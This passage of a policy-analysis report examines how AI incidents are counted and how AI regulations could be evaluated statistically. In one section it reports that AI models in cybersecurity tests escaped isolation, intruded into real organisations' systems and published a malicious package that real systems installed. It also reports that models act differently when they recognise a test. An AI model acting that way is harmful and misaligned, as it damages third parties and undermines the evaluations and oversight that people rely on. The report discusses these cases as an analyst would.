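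One possible correction is to divide incidents by the total amount of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, found that the number of reported incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. Much of the rise could therefore come from growth in AI and in news about it. But this correction can bias comparisons between countries, because the rate also depends on how much other AI news each country publishes. If a country has 10 incidents among 1,000 AI events, its rate is 1%. If its newspapers also cover another 1,000 funding rounds and product launches, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

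The amount of use would be a better denominator. Aviation fatalities, for example, can be counted per passenger mile, and by that measure they have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody publishes an equivalent rate for AI, which matters because use varies by country. Bick and colleagues found that American workers are about a third more likely to use generative AI than the Europeans they surveyed. If harm at work rose in proportion to the number of users, the United States would also have about a third more incidents per worker at the same level of safety.

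Comparisons over time have further problems. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its first bans, and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Until that is complete, a study of Europe before and after the Act would also be comparing two counting methods. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of this change only if it affected every country's count equally, which is doubtful if the new models process Polish articles better than the old software did. The monitor also collects articles on an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for weeks can be counted more than once.

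*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the same data to track the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, so the shares cannot show whether a rule against one kind of harm has worked.

### The safer country with more reports

Suppose Arland has 100 AI incidents in a year and people report 60% of them, while Belland has 150 and people report 20%. The public record would list 60 incidents in Arland and 30 in Belland, so Arland would appear to have twice as many incidents as Belland when it actually has a third fewer.

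A reporting law could produce this pattern. Suppose Arland once had 150 incidents and 30 reports, like Belland. It then passed a law that prevented a third of the incidents and required companies to report the rest, which tripled the share reported. Reports rose from 30 to 60 in Arland and stayed at 30 in Belland, so difference-in-differences would estimate that the law had *added* 30 incidents, when it had prevented 50. Sweden's confirmed COVID-19 cases similarly rose when it expanded testing, because a larger share of infections was detected.

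Two independent lists can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are on both, then the second list includes 20% of the first. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is 150. However, the two public collections are not independent, because both rely heavily on the press. An incident that made headlines is likely to be on both lists, and one that no journalist heard about is probably on neither. If this raised the overlap to 24, the same calculation would give 75.

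### What companies have to report

California's law on advanced models, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers only four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
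- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

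New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) copies this definition almost word for word but shortens the deadline. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Its code of practice (European Commission, 2025) gives deadlines for each type of harm for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act itself sets the deadlines for high-risk systems in *Article 73* (European Commission).

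| | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The four kinds of event above | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | The same four | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious harm to infrastructure, cybersecurity, people, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyberattacks, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | August 2025 |
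| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |

(Both American laws also require a report to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

Differences in definitions and dates alone would produce different counts from identical events. If a chatbot leads one user to serious psychological harm, a European signatory may have to report it within 15 days, while a Californian developer probably has nothing to report. Penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. For general-purpose models, the Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies may also fear that a report will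 count against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is doubtful whether this will hold in practice.

The high-risk duties might eventually provide the most useful data, since they cover systems used in hiring, education and public services. But the Commission has missed the August 2025 deadline that Article 73 set for guidance on them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance as still a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

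Researchers will see little of the American reports, because California and New York both exempt them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public gets an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Nobody outside government could use these summaries to check which incidents were reported to both states. There may be many, because the same few companies report to both. If so, a difference between the two totals would mostly reflect the deadlines and what each office chose to review.

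### Four incidents that nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that it had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

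The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a fictional target to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's setup had left them connected. In one case the model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The three affected organisations had not noticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the incidents the same day, so a collection that relies on press reports could now include them.

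The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it among further test runs with internet access while gathering files for METR, the independent organisation it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The public count for Anthropic was zero on 29 July, three on 30 July and four by September, although all four incidents had happened by late July. The company might have found them much later, or never, if OpenAI had not published its own incidents. A developer that doesn't search for incidents, or doesn't publish the ones it finds, still has a count of zero, so a country full of such developers would look safer than the United States. Governments can also add to the count by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, according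 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

As Anthropic describes them, none of the four cases seems to meet the Californian or New York definition, since nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the models did not hide what they had done. The EU's code lists cyberattacks by a model, with a five-day deadline, but it is unclear whether that covers models still in testing. An analyst would also have to choose whether to count incidents, test runs or affected systems, since the four incidents involved seven test runs, one of which affected 15 systems. Anthropic's account of the cause also changed. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted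 recklessly.

### How long a comparison of rare events takes

Even with perfect reporting, chance would make it hard to compare countries on serious incidents, because there are few of them. If two jurisdictions have true rates of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ incidents a year, the number of years of records needed to tell them apart is roughly

$$T = \frac{3.92}{(\sqrt{\lambda_1} - \sqrt{\lambda_2})^2}$$

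The formula uses square roots because the square root of a count has about the same chance variation whether the count is 10 or 1,000. Its variance is about ¼, so the difference between two such square roots has a variance of about ½. The 3.92 is (1.96 + 0.84)² × ½. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance that two equally safe jurisdictions would appear to differ, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

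| True incidents per year | Years needed | Expected incidents by then |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 1.1 | 46 and 23 |
| 4 and 2 | 11 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 228 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2 and 0.02 | 42 | 8 and 1 |

Detecting a halving takes about 69 incidents in total, however long they take to accumulate. Even a regime that prevents nine disasters out of ten (the last row) would take about four decades to detect, though the formula is less accurate for such small counts. These figures are optimistic because they assume constant rates and independent incidents. But AI systems change every few months, and one faulty test environment contributed to all four of Anthropic's incidents.

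Every country will probably record zero AI catastrophes over the next few years. Suppose a strict regime has a rate of 0.1 disasters a year and a lax one 0.2. The chance of no disaster in five years is $e^{-5\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the yearly rate, which gives 61% under the strict regime and 37% under the lax one. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.02, the chances are 95% and 90%, so five years without a disaster is the likely result under either regime. If neither regime has had a disaster, comparing their records gives no reason to prefer one.

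A single disaster would not show which regime is safer either, because if the two were equally dangerous, the first disaster would be as likely under one as under the other. It would take six disasters under one regime and none under the other to make chance an unlikely explanation at the 5% level, since equally dangerous regimes would produce six disasters all on one side with a probability of 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Any government would change its rules before that many disasters had happened.

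### Near misses, audits and tests

Because disasters are rare, analysts can try to measure something more common that correlates with them, such as near misses. The EU's code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If there were 50 near misses for every disaster, 0.2 and 0.1 disasters a year would correspond to 10 and 5 near misses a year, and the comparison would take under five years instead of 228.

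Comparing countries by their near misses works only if near misses turn into disasters equally often in both. Suppose Arland has 20 near misses a year, of which 1 in 200 becomes a disaster, and Belland has 10, of which 1 in 50 does. Arland has twice as many near misses but, on average, half as many disasters. Near misses are also likely to be reported even less consistently than incidents, because they have no victims to complain. Under the EU's code, companies are expected to report near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident, so a company with many near misses and no serious incident needn't report any.

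AI has one advantage over aviation here, since a developer can replay a near miss. In one of the July cases, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If developers published such replays, analysts could weight each near miss by how close it came to doing harm. But only the company that has the model and the records can run them.

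An audit can be done before anything goes wrong, but its results depend on what the auditor checks. California and New York can fine large developers for breaking safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. Suppose one developer promises 20 checks before every release and performs 18, while another promises 5 and performs all 5. An audit would find two violations at the first and none at the second, so counting violations would rank the less careful company as safer. An audit of documents alone would also have missed the fault in Anthropic's tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, and both the company and its partner believed this. Where the law requires audits, their value also depends on enforcement, as New York City's hiring law showed.

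Testing models directly can produce a lot of data quickly. Anthropic built a simulated version of a flawed exercise like the ones in the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Around 15 runs of each model would detect a gap that large. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

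Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of its model Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage from the company's report quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer. A law that rewarded good scores could make this worse by encouraging developers to train models on scenarios like those in the tests. The three models in Anthropic's simulation came from one company under the same laws, so a gap of 50 percentage points can arise without any difference in regulation.

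## A test of the EU's high-risk rules planned before they apply

Researchers have made nearly all the comparisons so far when they could already see the outcomes, such as deaths, deals or patents. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, so researchers can decide how to test them before any results exist. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, applies them to uses such as hiring software from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The design below is this report's own illustration, and its figures for firms are invented.

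### The question and three rival answers

Suppose the researchers choose hiring. They want to estimate how the duties on hiring software, as the EU enforces them, would change the share of private EU firms with at least 50 employees that use AI to screen job applicants in the first half of 2029, compared with postponing the duties further.

The study compares against a further postponement, under which firms would still expect the duties eventually, so it can't show what Europe would look like if the Act had never existed. It leaves out public bodies because older systems meant for them have a separate deadline, in August 2030.

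Data on firms' use of AI can show a possible harm of the duties but not a benefit, so the researchers also need an outcome that could show one. They could send employers pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name and record how often each version leads to an interview. The difference between the two rates is the callback gap. They would measure it at firms that screened applicants with AI in early 2027 and at firms that screened by hand, inside and outside the EU.

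People disagree about what the duties will do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and thinks the postponement only gave Brussels more time. The European Commission, in its official overview *AI Act*, presents the rules and accompanying measures as a way to build trust and strengthen uptake, investment and innovation. The duties may also have little effect, as with New York City's hiring law. None of these views includes a numerical prediction, so the researchers have to supply one for each, ideally one that people who hold the view accept beforehand.

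| View | Use of AI to screen applicants | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|
| The duties are too heavy | Falls by 3 points or more | No prediction |
| The duties build trust | Rises by 1 point or more | Narrows by 1 point or more |
| The duties change little | Moves by less than 1 point | Moves by less than 1 point |

The researchers should say in advance that a 2-point fall in the use of AI would fit none of the three, because otherwise each side will claim it as evidence for its own view.

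### Registering the choices

A registered plan is a dated public document in which researchers commit to their estimand, data and calculations before they see the outcomes. They can amend it later, but readers can see what changed, when and why.

Without a plan, a team might reasonably compare the EU with the United States, with Britain or with a mix of countries, over any of four periods, using any of five outcomes, which makes 60 possible analyses. If the law had no effect and each analysis had a 5% chance of finding one anyway, about three would find one. The chance of at least one false finding would be 95% if the analyses were independent, but they would overlap, so the true figure is lower. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes how researchers who try many analyses on small datasets get surprising results that journals like to publish but later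 studies seldom reproduce. In the patent study of EU laws, the choice of comparator alone could reverse the finding.

Registration doesn't remove all of researchers' freedom in how they analyze data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams had to submit an analysis plan before running their models. They still produced 1,253 estimates, of which about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include, but these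 and the researchers' characteristics left 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They had two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as pensions and housing, and could compare countries with each other or with their own past. He adds that most of the estimates lay in a narrow range around zero. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agree that specifying the hypothesis carefully is a key lesson, though they had meant to imitate the loose questions that social scientists usually face. Engzell's objection seems right, and it applies here because a plan that committed researchers only to "the effect of the AI Act on innovation" would still allow most of the 60 analyses.

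Researchers' politics might also affect their results, and AI regulation is at least as contested as immigration. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates and reported that teams in favour of immigration had found more positive effects than teams opposed to it, mostly because they had chosen different models. But in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found that this result depended on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Once they corrected the error, the association was no longer significant, so these data provide no good evidence of ideological bias.

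For the AI Act, several teams could write their code for the same registered estimand using only 2027 data, which cannot show any effect of duties that don't yet apply. They would then run the unchanged code on the later data, and the organisers would publish all the estimates. Any remaining spread in the estimates would be a fair measure of how much the answer depends on who does the analysis.

### Adding a third difference

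The revised study of venture deals after the GDPR used a triple difference, subtracting the gap in less exposed industries from the gap in exposed ones. For the AI Act, the exposed use is screening job applicants, and the comparison could be sales forecasting, which the Act does not regulate. Chatbots and text generators would be a poor comparison because the Act imposes transparency duties on them. The researchers survey the same firms about both uses.

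| Firms using AI (%) | Early 2027 | Early 2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, screening applicants | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| EU, sales forecasting | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Outside the EU, screening applicants | 14 | 24 | +10 |
| Outside the EU, sales forecasting | 24 | 30 | +6 |

Four things produced these numbers. Every use grew by 6 points everywhere. A weak European economy lowered each use in the EU by 2 points. Better screening software raised screening worldwide by 4 points. The duties lowered screening in the EU by 3 points, which is the effect to recover.

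| Comparison | Calculation | Estimate | Confounder left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, EU against outside | 5 − 10 | −5 | Weak European economy |
| EU, screening against forecasting | 5 − 4 | +1 | Better screening software |
| Triple difference | (5 − 4) − (10 − 6) | −3 | None of these |

Comparing the two uses within the EU even gets the sign wrong. The triple difference recovers −3 because it relies on a weaker assumption than parallel trends. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) explains that trends may differ between places and between uses, as long as the gap between the two uses would have changed by the same amount in both places without the policy.

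The comparison fails when something other than the duties affects only screening and only in the EU. For example, if the European slump also made firms recruit less, and this lowered their use of screening software by another 2 points, the estimate would be −5. A European court ruling on automated decisions about job applicants could have the same effect. The table would not show which part of the estimate came from the duties.

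The estimate also depends on the scale. In proportional terms, screening grew relative to forecasting by a factor of 1.25 in the EU and 1.37 outside it. The ratio of these factors is 0.91, so the duties appear to have cut screening by 9%, or about 1.5 points instead of 3. The researchers have to register the scale along with the rest of their plan.

The duties may also affect the uses that serve as comparisons. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) shows that a triple-difference design then estimates the difference between the effects on the two groups. Suppose the true effect is −3 points. If cautious lawyers also led EU firms to give up some AI forecasting, and its use fell by 1 point, the estimate would be −2. If vendors also changed their screening software worldwide, and its use outside the EU fell by 1 point, the estimate would be −1, a third of the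 true effect.

Choosing the outside jurisdictions takes care for the same reason. Norway is a poor choice because the postponing regulation is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area, so the Act is likely to apply there as well. Colorado is also a poor choice because its new law on automated decisions will cover hiring from January 2027. Britain, Switzerland and Australia are candidates if they don't pass similar laws first.

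Removing more confounders requires more data, because each subtraction adds noise. With the shares above and independent answers, a comparison of screening alone would need about 4,500 firms in each place in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. The triple difference would need about 11,000. Interviewing the same firms twice would reduce both numbers. The researchers would also need about twenty outside countries for placebo tests, because the EU, like Italy, is a single treated place, and adding firms doesn't change that.

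Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna warn that subtracting one estimate from another can give a badly biased result when the analyst also adjusts for characteristics such as firm size, because the two estimates may average over different mixes of firms. In this test, the same firms answer both questions, so the mixes are identical.

### Products launched before the deadline

Anticipation will be unusually strong because vendors have a legal incentive to launch early. If a vendor has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

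Suppose vendors normally launch 12 new screening tools in the EU each quarter, but bring 6 launches forward from the first quarter of 2028 to before December 2027. They then launch 18 tools in the last quarter of 2027 and 6 in the first quarter of 2028. Launches fall by two-thirds between the two quarters, but the half-year total is still the usual 24.

The exemption also delays the law's effect on firms that use AI. A firm that bought its screening tool in 2026 can keep using it, so a survey in early 2028 would show little change even if the duties severely hampered new products. The estimand therefore refers to 2029. Some vendors may avoid major design changes to stay exempt, leaving European employers with outdated software, so the survey should ask when the tool last had a major update.

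When people expect a treatment, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna advise moving its date back to when they began to react. That works badly here because firms have known about the Act since 2021, and the AI market has changed greatly since then. The illustrative design instead uses the first half of 2027 as its baseline and discards the second half, when the rush is most likely. If anticipation of the duties had already reduced AI use in the EU by 2 percentage points by early 2027, the study would miss that drop.

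### Eight months between two dates

From December 2027 to August 2028, the duties apply to screening software but not to AI in medical devices. Both are high-risk under the Act, and a recession or a shortage of investors in Europe would probably hurt both. Launches of AI medical devices can therefore serve as an extra comparison inside the EU, with each product type's EU launches measured against its launches elsewhere.

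The later date for devices provides a second test. If the duties reduce launches, EU launches of screening tools should fall relative to the rest of the world from December 2027, and launches of devices only from August 2028. A general European slump would reduce both at the same time. A recruitment slump would reduce launches of screening tools but not of devices, even after August 2028. A confounder could produce the same pattern as the law only if it affected each industry when that industry's duties began.

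The rush complicates the comparison, because device makers will want to launch before August, in the same months when their launches serve as the baseline. Suppose the duties reduce launches of screening tools by 10% while the rush raises launches of devices by 20%. The ratio is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75, so the duties appear to have cut launches by 25%. The eight months are therefore better for testing the timing of the effect than for measuring its size.

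The researchers also can't simply pool the two groups. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that in a triple difference with several start dates, pooling everyone who isn't yet treated can bias the estimate. When they re-examined a study of carbon trading in China, they found a significant effect on low-carbon patents with the usual regression, but a smaller, non-significant effect with their own method.

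The list of products in the second group is not fully settled. Machinery makers already have an exemption, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. If it relieves device makers of most of those duties, there will be little change to test in August 2028. The researchers should finalize the list after that decision and before December.

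### Dates and outcomes that should show no effect

Two checks can reveal a confounder that the triple difference leaves in. One is a placebo test on earlier dates. For this, the 2027 survey would ask firms when they started and stopped using AI for each task, which gives rough figures back to 2025. (Managers may forget tools they dropped, so the earlier figures will be less reliable.)

The original deadline of 2 August 2026 is an obvious candidate for a placebo date, because the EU cancelled it days beforehand. But some firms may have prepared for it until Parliament approved the postponement in June, so a gap between the EU and the comparison jurisdictions at that date could reflect either a confounder or anticipation. The test therefore also needs dates in 2025 that have no connection with the Act.

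The other check is a negative control, an outcome that the policy can't affect but the suspected confounder would. If the suspected confounder is a fall in EU recruiting, the number of vacancies per firm is a good choice, since rules on screening software should hardly change how many people a firm wants to hire. If vacancies fell by 10% in the EU and stayed level elsewhere, the estimate of −3 would be suspect. Payroll software would be a bad control because a hiring slump would barely affect it, so finding no change in its use wouldn't rule out a slump. Screening software without AI would also be a bad control because the policy could affect it, since firms might switch to it to avoid the duties.

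Researchers have to specify in the plan what they will do if the result is bad, because those who find a worrying gap in vacancies will be tempted to adjust for it in whichever way preserves their estimate.

### How far the trends may differ

A clean placebo test can't prove that the gap between the two uses would have kept changing equally. Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusion fails. Economists now most often use the method of Rambachan and Roth (2023), which builds on work by Manski and Pepper. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), guidance on difference-in-differences now recommends such an analysis.

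*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) sets out their main version. Let $\delta$ be the departure from parallel trends in a period. The analyst assumes that

$$|\delta_{\text{after}}| \le M \times \max|\delta_{\text{before}}|$$

Setting $M = 0$ assumes exactly parallel trends, and $M = 1$ is the assumption that gave a range of −15 to +5 for Arland's law. Suppose the triple difference for early 2025 to early 2027, when no duties applied, came to −1.2 points. The estimate for the duties is −3, with a 95% interval of ±2.1 from sampling error.

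| $M$ | Possible effect, ignoring sampling error | Possible effect, with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −5.1 to −0.9 |
| 0.5 | −3.6 to −2.4 | −5.7 to −0.3 |
| 1 | −4.2 to −1.8 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| 2 | −5.4 to −0.6 | −7.5 to +1.5 |

The conclusion that the duties reduced the use of AI holds only if $M$ is below about 0.75, meaning that the trends differ after the duties apply by less than about three-quarters as much as they did before. That is hard to defend for a technology that changes this fast. The last column is simplified because it ignores uncertainty about the −1.2. The real method allows for that uncertainty, and Roth and colleagues note that its intervals tend to widen when the uncertainty is larger.

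Rambachan and Roth's other version assumes that the earlier trend continues and may bend only by a limited amount. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that allowing no bend means extending the earlier trend in a straight line. Screening in the EU would then have fallen another 1.2 points without the duties, and the duties' effect would be −1.8 points. The two versions can support different conclusions from the same data, so the researchers should register which one they will rely on and the value of $M$ at which they will give up the claim.

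### Another postponement, or different software

The duties may take effect later than planned. A main reason for the last delay was that the technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to comply, were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

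The plan can deal with a new delay by starting the treatment on the date the duties actually apply. December 2027 would then become another placebo date, and the surveys already done would add to the pre-policy data. If the EU postponed the duties beyond 2029, the researchers should report that they have no estimate rather than quietly changing the study to measure the effects of the Act's announcement.

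A delay would also change what the study measures. The EU postponed the duties partly because applying them without standards would have raised costs. If it applies them only when they look affordable, the study will estimate the effects of duties that officials had reason to expect would do little harm. The results will be a poor guide to what would have happened if the duties had applied in August 2026.

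AI may also change enough during a two-year study to make the survey's questions outdated. By 2029 a firm might use a general-purpose assistant to read applications instead of screening software. The survey should therefore ask whether any AI system reads or ranks applicants, without naming product types. A new kind of assistant could also reach America in 2028 and Europe a year later. If the Act caused the delay, the delay is part of the effect being estimated, but if data protection rules caused it, it is a confounder that affects screening in the EU more than forecasting. The researchers could drop firms that use the new assistant, but that would remove some of the Act's effect if the Act had kept the assistant out of Europe.

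### How much a positive finding should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely that the duties reduce the use of AI in hiring by a meaningful amount and that they don't. A study then reports a reduction. How far the person should move depends on how often such a study reports one when it is real, and how often when it isn't. If the figures are 30% and 20%, the new belief is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.60$$

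The 30% is low because a single treated place and noisy surveys make real effects easy to miss. The 20% is well above the usual 5% because the 5% accounts only for chance, and confounders also produce false findings.

| Reports an effect when there is one | Reports an effect when there is none | Belief after a positive finding | Belief after no finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
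| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

A weak study that finds no effect changes the belief even less, from 50% to 47%. Three positive findings from weak studies would raise it to 77% if their errors were independent. If all three compared the EU with the same few countries, they would share most of their confounders, and the third would add little to the first. A researcher who tried 60 analyses and reported the best one would nearly always find an effect, whether or not one existed, so the finding would provide almost no evidence.

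Researchers can estimate this design's false-positive rate and its power to detect a 3-point reduction before December 2027. For the false-positive rate, they run the registered calculation on many placebo dates and on outside countries, as if the duties had applied in each case, and count how often they find an effect. If they find one in 4 of 20 runs, the false-positive rate is about 20%. For power, they subtract 3 points from the placebo country's use of screening software after the placebo date, rerun the calculation, and count how often they detect the reduction.
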